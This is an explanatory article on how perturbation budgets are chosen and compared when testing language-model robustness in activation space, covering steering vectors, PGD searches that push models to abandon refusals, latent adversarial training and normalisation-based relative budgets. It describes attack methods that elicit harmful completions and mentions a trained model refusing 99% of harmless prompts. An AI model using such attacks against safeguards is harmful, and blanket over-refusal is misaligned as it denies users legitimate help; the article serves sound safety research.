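# Choosing and comparing perturbation budgets in activation space

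## What a perturbation budget is and why one is needed

A perturbation budget is the largest change that a test may make to a neural network's internal state. Researchers run such tests on language models to find out how robust a model's behaviour is. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone changes the numbers it computes while producing its answer. The refusal looks more robust if it takes a larger change to overcome it, but researchers have not agreed on a unit for measuring the size of the change.

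### The vector behind each token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation in three phases. An embedding step gives each token its starting vector. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses those probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs again.

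Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h.

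A perturbation is a vector δ, with as many entries as h, that an experimenter adds at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + δ. The rest of the model then runs as usual. Later layers also only add to the stream, so information in it, including δ, persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues note. Every layer after the injection therefore computes on altered input, and attention can carry the alteration to later tokens. The prompt and the weights are unchanged, so apart from chance in picking tokens, any difference in the answer comes from δ.

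### Optimised, fixed and random perturbations

Experimenters choose δ in one of three ways, and the budget constrains something different in each.

The simplest perturbation to picture is the steering vector, a fixed direction that the experimenter adds to the activations for every prompt. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the second set from the first. They multiplied the difference by a steering coefficient and added the result while the model processed a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with a declaration of love. They tuned both the layer and the coefficient, and report that the coefficient is typically below 15.

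The size of the push is the coefficient times the length of the vector, and that length varies. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately leaves its vectors at whatever length the subtraction produces, so a coefficient of 4 can mean a much larger push for one concept than for another.

An optimised perturbation is fitted to each prompt separately, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). The experimenter starts from some small δ, computes the gradient to find the direction in which a slight change to δ would most increase the unwanted behaviour, and takes a step in that direction. If the step carries δ outside the budget, the projection moves it back to the nearest permitted point. The cycle then repeats. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used PGD to attack image classifiers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves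 Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied it to the residual stream. In their refusal experiments, they searched at four layers at once, with a separate budget at each, for perturbations that made a harmful completion more likely. Their purpose was latent adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave well while its activations are under attack.

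A perturbation can also be random noise, with no target. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option and added Gaussian noise at one layer while the model wrote its answer. They set the noise to 2% of the size of the last prompt token's vector. Deceptive answers flipped to honest ones significantly more often than the reverse, and the researchers take this as a sign that deception is the less stable state.

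Noise also serves as a check on the other two methods. A big enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, so a steering result means little without a random push of equal size for comparison. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers a model from one language to another, includes this control, using random directions scaled to the length of the steering push. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so the control is as large as the steering push but has almost no component along it.

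### The worst-case test

With an optimised perturbation the test has a compact mathematical form. Write g for the part of the model after the chosen layer, y for the behaviour the model ought to show, and L for a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from y. The test looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(g(h+\delta),\, y\big)$$

A perturbation budget ε is the largest size ‖δ‖ that a perturbation δ may have, and the problem is to find the most damaging perturbation within that budget. Mądry and colleagues formulated this problem for changes to an input image, and *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a hidden layer. Researchers can also look for the smallest ε at which the model's behaviour fails.

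The worst case is useful because it supports a guarantee. If the loss stays low at the maximum, it stays low for every permitted δ, including those nobody has thought of. However, PGD only searches for the maximum. If it finds a damaging δ, the model has failed, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. Mądry and colleagues examined this on image classifiers by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. This evidence comes from small image models and may not apply to the residual stream of a language model.

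### Why the search needs a bound

If ε is unlimited, setting δ = h′ − h can replace h with any other activation h′, such as the one the model would have at that point if it were halfway through a harmful answer. This erases what the model computed about the prompt. If the refusal disappears, the experimenter learns that the later layers can write harmful text when they receive an activation that goes with harmful text, but hardly anything about how robust the refusal was.

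*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) looks back on an experiment that shows how much a perturbation can do when its size is not limited. The researchers froze the weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. For each of 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, they optimised one vector to make that sentence as probable as possible, with no limit on the vector's length in the objective. They added the vector at a single layer, at the first position only. At middle layers, this made GPT-2 reproduce the sentences almost word for word, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. (The term "steering vector" comes from this work, where it meant a vector that produces one exact sentence.) An earlier version on LSTMs, an older type of network, added the vector at every step and could recover even strings of randomly drawn tokens,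 nearly perfectly up to a length of 28. The GPT-2 result does not mean that the model was already disposed to produce those 256 sentences. Likewise, if a vector of unlimited length makes a model produce a harmful sentence, that is no evidence that the model's refusal is weak.

Large budgets can also make a test uninformative by breaking the model. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered four language models toward chosen concepts, then subtracted a direction for the concept from the residual stream to test how well the steering held up. When the subtracted vector was twice as long as the typical activation, the outputs lost most of the concept and nearly all of their fluency, for every steering method on every model. Researchers cannot use the test at that strength to distinguish robust models from fragile ones, because none of the models still writes coherent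 text.

At the other extreme, a budget of zero changes nothing. The output probabilities vary smoothly with δ, so a small enough ε always leaves the model's most likely next token unchanged, barring an exact tie. Every model passes a test with a budget that small, even a badly behaved one, as long as it behaves well by default. Informative budgets lie between these extremes, and the formula does not determine where.

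### Why images had an easier answer

Researchers studying image classifiers faced the same choice, but they could judge a budget by looking at the images. A pixel's brightness is commonly a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets an attack change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, use this budget against models that answer questions about pictures. After every step of the attack, they bring the image back within both the budget and the range of valid pixel values. Readers can check that 8/255 is a small change by comparing the two pictures side by side. Mądry and colleagues' rationale for image budgets in general is that the permitted changes should capture perceptual similarity, though they acknowledge that a cap on each pixel does this only roughly.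 If a picture looks the same to a person but the classifier changes its label, the classifier is clearly at fault.

Unlike images, activations have no human viewer who could judge whether h and h + δ look alike, so there is no outside standard for calling δ small. Casper and colleagues point to two further differences. Pixels all have comparable ranges, while each neuron in a hidden layer may have its own, so a change of 0.5 can be trivial in one coordinate and extreme in another. Also, every grid of valid pixel values is an image, but some activations correspond to no input, so a perturbation can push the model into a state that no prompt would produce. To lower that risk, Casper and colleagues clipped the perturbed activations to the minimum and maximum they had seen in the same batch of data.

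Close to the input, one can try to find a substitute for the viewer's judgment. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares a budget on word embeddings with the distances between words and their misspellings, between synonyms and between antonyms. A budget of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling. This comparison gives the number some meaning, but the paper calls it a heuristic proxy. It also ignores direction, so a perturbation of the same length as a typo need not correspond to a typo.

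### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show what the numbers in a budget mean. Let h = (3, 4, 12).

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a vector. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For h this is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest entry, which for h is 12. The perturbation δ = (1, 2, −2) has an L2 norm of 3 and an L∞ norm of 2. Its relative size, as a share of the activation's length, is 3/13, or about 23%.

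To see what a perturbation does, suppose the rest of the model computes a score equal to the first entry plus the second minus half the third, and refuses whenever the score is above zero. For h the score is 3 + 4 − 6 = 1, so the model refuses. Here are four perturbations.

| δ | L2 norm | L∞ norm | Share of activation's L2 norm | Score of h + δ | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 2 | 23% | 5 | yes |
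| (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 23% | −0.5 | no |
| (−0.44, −0.44, 0.22) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 5.1% | 0 | no |
| (−0.4, −0.4, 0.4) | 0.69 | 0.4 | 5.3% | 0 | no |

The perturbations (1, 2, −2) and (0, 0, 3) have the same L2 length, but the first makes the refusal firmer and the second ends it. Because length alone predicts very little about a perturbation's effect, worst-case tests search across directions for the smallest perturbation that ends the refusal. Under L2, this is (−0.44, −0.44, 0.22), with a length of two thirds. Under L∞, it is (−0.4, −0.4, 0.4), with a length of 0.4. The model and the refusal are the same in both cases, so the breaking point depends on the norm.

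The raw L2 norm also depends on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary. A second model whose activations are all ten times larger, and whose score uses weights ten times smaller, gives the same answer to every prompt. Its activation is (30, 40, 120), and the shortest perturbation that ends its refusal has an L2 norm of 6.7. The raw norm makes the second model look ten times as robust as the first, even though the perturbation is 5.1% of the activation's norm in both models.

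### Four choices behind one number

A reported budget depends on four choices: the norm, the scale (raw units or a fraction of the activation norm), the layer, and the coefficient, which is the strength of the perturbation (the ε of a search or the multiplier on a steering vector). Changing any of these changes what the reported number means.

Perturbation budgets set in different norms cannot be compared directly. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) settles on an L∞ budget of 0.0001 for the embeddings of BERT, an older text model, which limits the change to each entry. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) sets an L2 budget, which limits the length of the whole perturbation, and reports diminishing returns beyond 1. A vector with d entries, each of size ε, has an L2 norm of ε√d, so in BERT's base version, with 768 entries, the L∞ budget permits an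 L2 length of up to about 0.003. An L2 budget of 1 is about 360 times larger than that, although the original figures differ by a factor of 10,000.

The effect of a push depends on the layer where it is applied. When Turner and colleagues injected a vector for weddings into GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its effect on the topic grew with the injection layer up to layer 6 and then declined. Activations also tend to grow with depth, so a fixed raw ε is a smaller fraction of the activation's norm in later layers.

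Perturbation lengths are hard to compare across models because activation norms vary widely. Castillo and colleagues measured typical norms from 13 to 7,459 in their four models. A perturbation of length 13 is as long as the whole activation in one of these models and less than 0.2% of it in another, which is why they state every strength as a fraction of the activation norm. Researchers often treat results obtained under different sets of choices as comparable anyway. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* fixed its layers and budget on one model, Qwen3-8B, and carried them over unchanged to other model families.

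*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained simple classifiers to detect moral content in a model's activations, then added random noise to the activations until the classifiers failed. When the noise was measured in raw units, the classifiers for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, looked about 2.3 times as fragile as those for a conventional model. A control that accounted for the size of the activations showed that the difference arose because the mixture-of-experts model had smaller activations, so the same noise disturbed them more.

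## The view that a budget is a local setting

One way to deal with an arbitrary unit is to treat ε as a setting that researchers tune for one model, one layer and one kind of attack, with no meaning elsewhere. Researchers already think of learning rates this way. A learning rate of 0.001 may suit two networks, but researchers don't infer from this that the networks have something in common.

### A fair test for two versions of one model

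The view is most convincing for comparisons between versions of the same model. Suppose a team copies a chat model, trains the copy to refuse more firmly, and attacks both versions with PGD at layer 16 under an L2 budget of 2. The attack succeeds on 60% of harmful prompts against the original and 20% against the copy. The team does not need to know whether 2 is large or small in general. Both versions have residual streams of the same width, activations of nearly the same size, and layers that do much the same things. A perturbation of length 2 is therefore a comparable change in both, and the team can attribute the difference in success rates to the training.

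The team still needs a value of ε that can reveal a difference between the two versions. Instead of relying on one value, it can test many and report the attack success rate at each. If the copy does better throughout the range, the conclusion does not depend on which of those values the team chooses.

Models that share base weights do not always share an activation scale. If training enlarges the activations at the tested layer, the trained copy will look more robust at the same budget even if its refusals are no firmer. Measuring the average activation norm in both versions is an easy way to check for this.

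### How latent adversarial training uses ε

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a practical example of the local view. In the refusal experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, each training example consists of a harmful prompt, a harmful answer r and a refusal c. P(r | δ) is the probability that the model gives answer r when the perturbation δ is added to its activations. Training repeats three steps.

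1. With the weights frozen, PGD searches for a δ that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. It minimises −log P(r | δ) − log(1 − P(c | δ)), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε at each attacked layer. The search perturbs only the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the defence aim at different answers.
2. With δ still in place, the researchers update the weights towards the opposite goal, minimising −log P(c | δ) − log(1 − P(r | δ)). The model learns to refuse despite the perturbation.
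3. They remove δ and train on harmless conversations, so that the model stays useful. For Llama 3 they did this by penalising departures from the original model's predictions.

The budget ε determines how difficult the training is. If ε is too small, δ rarely comes close to preventing a refusal, and the model learns little. If ε is too large, δ can erase the information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the model may learn to refuse both.

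Sheshadri and colleagues treated the L2 bound as a hyperparameter and chose it in every experiment by a sweep, trying a range of values and keeping one that worked well. In one side experiment they also rescaled the activation space before applying the bound. As a rule of thumb, they used four evenly spaced layers: 8, 16, 24 and 30 for refusal, and 4, 12, 20 and 28 for removing backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on harmful behaviour).

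The sweeps produced a useful defence. One attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 13.5%, and a combination that included LAT reduced it to 6.8%. The combination also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

These results are not in units of ε, because the attacks that matter are text and perturbing activations is only a training device. Casper and colleagues say in their earlier work on LAT that they do not have in mind an attacker with access to the activations, and that resisting latent perturbations is not their final goal. If ε is only a means to robustness against text attacks, it does not need a meaning of its own.

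The drawback of a local budget is that someone has to tune it. Sheshadri and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) report that the dataset, layers and perturbation size were all influential, and that LAT can be hard to configure. Casper and colleagues also found LAT sensitive to the layer, and wrote that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to select in a principled way.

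More recent sweeps show how local the best setting can be. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, trained language models to classify film reviews while resisting adversarial text. They compared standard LAT, which updates all the weights, with a cheaper version that trains a small added module. These are the layers they attacked during training and the radii they used:

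| Model | Standard LAT (best in sweep) | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | layer 4, ε = 1.0 | layer 4, ε = 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | layer 8, ε = 1.5 | layer 18, ε = 0.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | layer 4, ε = 0.5 | layer 4, ε = 0.2 |

The radius changes with the model and, on the same model, with the defence. On Pythia-1.4B, the lower-compute version needed different settings again for other tasks, with layer 12 and a radius of 0.2 for detecting spam, and layer 18 and a radius of 0.3 for checking passwords. These chosen settings are weaker evidence of sensitivity than full curves would be, because they don't show how much worse the neighbouring values were, but they don't support the idea of one correct radius.

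### One setting for three model families

By contrast, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues carried their perturbation settings over from Qwen3-8B to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They used a radius of 6 at the embedding and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They applied LAT to 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, none of which mentions a harmful request. The model learns to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while a perturbation pushes it to agree.

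The settings worked on all three. On Mistral-7B, eight training steps reduced attack success by 82% on average across direct harmful requests and five jailbreak methods. Direct requests remained the hardest case, where attack success fell from 79% to 33%. Most measures of usefulness held steady, but accuracy on Lambada, a word-prediction test, fell from 68% to 59%.

Merzouk and colleagues also varied the training radius, the size of the perturbations during training. A larger radius makes training harder for the model but does not strengthen the final attack. Attack success fell steadily as the radius grew, with clearly diminishing returns beyond 1. They conclude that a radius of 6 lies on a plateau, and give this as a reason for transferring it without retuning.

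The choice of layer mattered more. When they attacked one layer at a time, layers 8 to 16 gave the largest reductions in attack success, while the embedding and final layers were much less effective. Attacking several layers together reached a given attack success rate in fewer training steps than attacking any single layer.

Other researchers also reuse settings across models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes using LAT to train models not to leak information, with the same radius of 2 for Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B. The layers are at roughly 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of each model's depth. The LAT runs in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) use a bound of 6 at the embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24, with 16 search steps. This is so close to Merzouk and colleagues' configuration that 6 looks like a default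 copied from project to project.

### Why tuning was delicate in one study and easy in another

Part of the answer is that the two groups used ε for different purposes. Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT for refusal, backdoors and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and combined it with several other training methods. They judged each result by both robustness and general performance. The plateau Merzouk and colleagues describe is in attack success, for one training method on one model. Attack success cannot fall below zero, so a curve that approaches zero has to flatten even if a larger radius is still changing the model.

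Some of those changes could be harmful. A model can reach a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything. In Merzouk and colleagues' comparison, for example, the baseline trained with standard LAT refused 99% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, while the original Qwen3-8B refused 53% and the team's own method refused 66%. So even where attack success plateaus across a range of radii, the models trained at those radii may not be equally good.

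The length of training may also hide the effect of the radius. Merzouk and colleagues stopped training after 30 steps on Qwen3-8B, when the model began to lose general ability, and after 8 steps on Mistral-7B. If a larger radius mainly speeds up training, stopping earlier can compensate.

The search may also have stopped before reaching its limit. The *Sparse Autoencoders* configuration uses 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. Suppose the search starts from zero, each step moves every entry by about the learning rate, as some common optimisers do, and ε applies to each token separately. An entry can then move by at most about 0.016, and a vector of 4,096 entries by at most 0.016 × 64, or about 1.02, so a bound of 6 would have no effect. If Merzouk and colleagues used a similar step size, this would explain why raising ε above 1 did so little. By contrast, He and colleagues set the step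 in standard LAT to one fifth of ε and took eight steps, which is enough to reach the boundary at any radius. This explanation is a conjecture, but recording the length of δ at the end of each search would be an easy way to test it.

The success on three model families is evidence that a training recipe can transfer, but it is weaker evidence about ε. The sweep was on Qwen3-8B, so the plateau on Llama or Mistral could begin at a different ε. Merzouk and colleagues expect that tuning for each model would improve the results.

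### The matched random control

Within a single setting, researchers can separate the effect of a perturbation's direction from that of its size by using a matched random control, which is a random perturbation of the same length applied at the same layer and tokens. Any effect that the chosen perturbation has beyond the random one must come from its direction. Because both have the same length, the comparison doesn't depend on the unit used to measure it.

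As a control for LAT, Casper and colleagues also trained models on random perturbations of the same norm. LAT at the best layer usually gave a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested steering directions for seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, on four models. The learned directions clearly outperformed random ones of equal length. They also outperformed directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, which are a stricter control because they come from real activations.

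Random perturbations, used as a control, can have a large effect themselves. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared random perturbations with gradient-chosen ones. They gave each perturbation the same mean and standard deviation as the activation's entries, which makes it as long as the activation. At the most vulnerable layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gradient-chosen perturbations produced harmful answers to 82% of 100 harmful requests, and the random ones to 41%. Without the control, a reader might attribute the whole 82% to the choice of direction.

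However, surviving random noise is weak evidence about the worst case, because random noise has only a small component along any fixed direction. If a random vector in d dimensions has length 1, the squares of its d components add up to 1. No direction is special, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical component along a fixed direction is 1/√d. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, this is 1/64.

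Suppose that a perturbation of length 1 in the most damaging direction ends a refusal, and that only the component in this direction matters. A random perturbation of length 6 typically has a component of 6/64, or about 0.09, in that direction. A component of 1 would be more than ten standard deviations from the average, which will not happen in any feasible number of draws. The model could therefore pass a million random tests at length 6 and still fail against a perturbation of length 1 in the most damaging direction.

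In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a general form of this result. If the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label. If an attacker can instead search freely within m random dimensions, the factor drops to about √(d/m). When d = 4,096, searching 1% of the dimensions lowers the factor from 64 to 10. The estimates were accurate on the networks they tested.

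For a single random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem's flatness condition requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be over 20,000 times the length of the shortest damaging perturbation. The boundary for refusal in a language model may not be that flat. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, a random perturbation typically had a component of only about 1.6% of the activation norm along any given direction, yet it often ended the refusal. Either pushes that small are enough when they point the right way, or large noise disrupts the model in ways that a flat boundary doesn't capture. The factor of 64 therefore indicates how misleading random tests can be, but it isn't a reliable way to convert a random breaking point into a worst-case one.

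### A training setting is not a unit of measurement

A radius of 6 helped to train Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, but a perturbation of length 6 may not be equally severe in all three. A training setting only has to fall within a range that works, whereas a unit of measurement has to represent the same amount in every model. Wide working ranges can overlap even when the models' scales differ, so the same radius can work for all three.

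The matched random control does not provide such a unit. It can show that direction matters in each of two models, but not whether the two perturbations were equally large for their respective models. The control's strength also varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so the typical component of a random vector there is about 1/60 instead of 1/64.

On the local view, if refusal fails at a raw ε of 4 in one company's model and 8 in another's, it does not follow that the second model is more robust. A developer can still use a local budget to find out whether a round of safety training helped, but a customer choosing between the two companies' models needs a budget that means the same thing in both.

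## The view that a budget should be a fraction of the activation norm

The simplest way to carry a budget from one model to another is to divide the length of the perturbation by the length of the activation. The experimenter picks a direction d (a vector of length 1) and a fraction c, and replaces the activation h with

$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,d$$

With c = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as the activation, whether the activation's norm is 10 or 1,000. In a worst-case search, c sets the limit ‖δ‖ ≤ c‖h‖ on the perturbation δ. In both cases, c is a relative budget.

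Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* to steer Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They write that the fraction "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model". Castillo and colleagues also express steering strength as a fraction of the activation norm, and Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) use the same unit to audit 17 models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*

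A push of 10% of the activation norm has, by definition, the same relative length in every model and at every layer, but it is much less obvious that it disturbs the computation equally in each. Xenos and colleagues don't settle this in their experiments, because they choose the best-scoring strength separately for each concept.

### Norms grow with depth

The main practical reason for a relative budget is that activation norms grow with depth. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, a typical token's norm grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network. At that rate, the norm would grow by a factor of 1.045⁴⁸, or about 8, over 48 layers.

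Activation norms also grow with depth in newer models. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) found exponential growth in every model they tested, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The curves differ even within a family, so no single correction for depth would work for all of them. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports a much steeper rise for Llama-3.2-1B, from a mean norm of 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. That model has only 16 layers, so either the model name or the layer numbers must be wrong, and the hundredfold rise is a rough indication at best.

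With growth like this, a fixed raw push is a much larger fraction of the norm at the first layer than at the last. In GPT-2 XL, a push equal to 10% of the norm at the first layer is 1.2% of the norm at the last, while a push equal to 10% at the last layer would be 83% at the first. With the steeper figures, a raw budget of 5 falls from 54% of the norm to 0.5%. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, found that large coefficients in early layers degrade performance, and they attribute this to norm growth.

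The growth comes from the way the residual stream adds things up. If a layer adds an update f to the activation h, the new squared length is

$$\|h+f\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h\cdot f + \|f\|^2$$

An update at right angles to h has to be about 30% as long as h to produce 4.5% growth, while an update that points along h needs to be only 4.5% as long. For the growth to be exponential, the updates must get longer in proportion to the stream's norm. In GPT-2 XL this seems to happen largely because later layers have larger weights. One guess is that training produces this because a layer can't easily erase old information but can make it relatively small by writing new information at a larger scale.

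Other architectures don't necessarily behave this way. In a pilot experiment, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) replaced the running sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs, and the mean largest activation value fell from 97.9 to 38.9. Averaging alone explains part of this drop, since a weighted average can't exceed its largest input. A relative budget works for either design because the experimenter measures the norm instead of assuming a growth rate.

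Norms can also differ for reasons unrelated to depth. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, reports norms of about 430 at layer 10 of a Qwen model with weights compressed to four bits each, against about 50 in models at ordinary precision. A push of 60 in the first case and 7 in the second are both 14% of the norm, so comparing their raw sizes would be misleading. The paper attributes the gap in norms to compression. That is surprising, because compression should leave the weights nearly unchanged, and some of the gap may come from comparing different models.

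### What the next block reads

There is also a theoretical argument for the relative budget. In most current models, a layer's attention block and its feed-forward block each normalise their input before doing anything else. The usual method is RMSNorm. If x has n entries, RMSNorm computes

$$N(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where g is a learned vector that rescales each entry. If x becomes ten times longer, so does RMS(x), and the two changes cancel. For any positive number k, therefore, N(kx) = N(x), apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

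Now apply this to the perturbed activation. Write ĥ for h scaled to length 1. The relative rule gives h′ = ‖h‖(ĥ + c d), and so

$$N(h') = N(\hat h + c\,d)$$

The norm ‖h‖ cancels, so the next block's normalized input depends only on the direction of the activation, the direction of the push and the fraction c. A push of fixed length s would instead give N(ĥ + (s/‖h‖) d), which changes with the scale of the activations.

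The same reasoning explains why a raw push of fixed size has less effect as norms grow. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that normalisation scales gradients in proportion to 1/RMS(x). If an activation is ten times longer, the same small push therefore changes the next block's input by a tenth as much. RMS(x) depends on the whole vector, which is a reason to divide by the L2 norm rather than the largest coordinate.

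Normalisation preserves only the direction of an activation h, so a budget can be judged by how far it lets a perturbation δ turn h. If ‖δ‖ is at most c‖h‖, the possible endpoints of h + δ form a ball of radius c‖h‖ around the tip of h. The line from the origin that touches this ball at the largest angle to h is a tangent, so it meets the ball's radius at a right angle. This gives a right triangle with hypotenuse ‖h‖ and a side of length c‖h‖ opposite the angle at the origin. The sine of that angle is c, so the perturbation can turn the activation by at most arcsin(c).

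A perturbation whose norm is c times the activation norm can rotate the activation by at most arcsin(c), which is about 3.4 degrees for c = 0.06, 8 degrees for c = 0.14, and 30 degrees for c = 0.5. This limit approaches 90 degrees as c approaches 1. Above 1, the ball of reachable activations contains the origin, so a perturbation can leave the activation pointing in any direction.

The actual turn is often smaller than the limit. If the push makes an angle φ with h, the turn θ satisfies

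$$\tan\theta = \frac{c\sin\varphi}{1 + c\cos\varphi}$$

The activations of two tokens can receive the same relative push and turn by different amounts, depending on the angle between the push and the activation h. A push along h only makes h longer. With c = 0.5, a push at 60 degrees to h turns it by 19 degrees, and a push at 120 degrees turns it by 30 degrees, the maximum for this c.

There is good evidence that an activation's direction carries most of the information about a behaviour. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven models. Classifiers trained on direction alone were almost as accurate as those trained on the full activation, while those trained on the norm alone stayed near chance.

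### Where the argument stops

Blocks normalise what they read, but in the standard design they add their output to the stream without rescaling it to match. If f is the rest of the block's computation, the activation after the block is

$$h + \delta + f\big(N(h+\delta)\big)$$

Suppose h and δ both become ten times longer. The next block receives the same input after normalization and produces the same output, but that output is added to a residual stream ten times longer. The sum therefore points in a different direction, and the block after that receives a different input. The invariance holds only for the next block.

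Perturbations with the same relative budget can differ in size compared with the updates that the model's blocks make. If a block adds an update of length 3 at right angles to a stream of length 10, the update turns the stream by about 17 degrees. In a stream of length 100, the same update turns it by 1.7 degrees. A perturbation with c = 0.06 can turn either stream by up to 3.4 degrees, which is a fifth of the block's effect in the first case and twice its effect in the second.

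If every block's output also became ten times larger, the invariance would hold through the rest of the network. A relative budget is therefore exactly right for two models that differ only in the scale of the residual stream, like the pair in the earlier example. This argument doesn't cover two layers of one model or two separately trained models, because they differ in other ways too.

A push also has an effect that bypasses the later blocks. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect of steering on the output into the added vector itself, which the running sum carries to the end, and a remainder. The added vector's share of the final norm depends on the layer where it was added. In GPT-2 XL, a push of 6% of the norm at the first layer would make up only about 0.7% of the final norm if later blocks neither strengthened nor removed it, while the same percentage at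 the last layer would still be about 6%.

Aparin and Gaintseva isolated the effect that the derivation omits. At three quarters of each model's depth, they rotated the activations until they had a cosine of 0.7 with a concept's direction. They then varied only the length of the activations, so the next block read the same input each time. Making the activations 20% longer still improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Steering success varied by only about 2.5 percentage points. The extra length can only have acted through the sums that come after the next block reads its input.

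A different architecture could extend the invariance. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes a model whose updates do not depend on the norm of the residual stream, and in which each layer turns the stream by about the same amount on average. In such a model, scaling h and δ together should matter much less in later layers.

### Whose norm counts as typical

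The rule does not specify which norm to use for ‖h‖. Xenos and colleagues use the activation norm of the token they are perturbing, so the length of the perturbation varies between tokens while the limit on the angle stays the same.

Raj instead divides the length of the push by the mean activation norm, measured at a layer while the model runs without steering. *Rule vs. Consequence* calls the same quantity the perturbation ratio. Every token gets a push of the same length, so the stated fraction is exact only for a token whose activation has the average norm. A token whose activation has half that norm gets twice the stated fraction.

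A third version differs mainly in its units. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) multiplies its steering coefficient by the token's RMS, which is the L2 norm divided by √n, so a coefficient of 8 corresponds to c = 8/√n. This is 12.5% of the norm in a model with 4,096 entries per activation and 17.7% in a model with 2,048. Comparing models of different widths therefore requires converting coefficients in RMS units to fractions of the norm.

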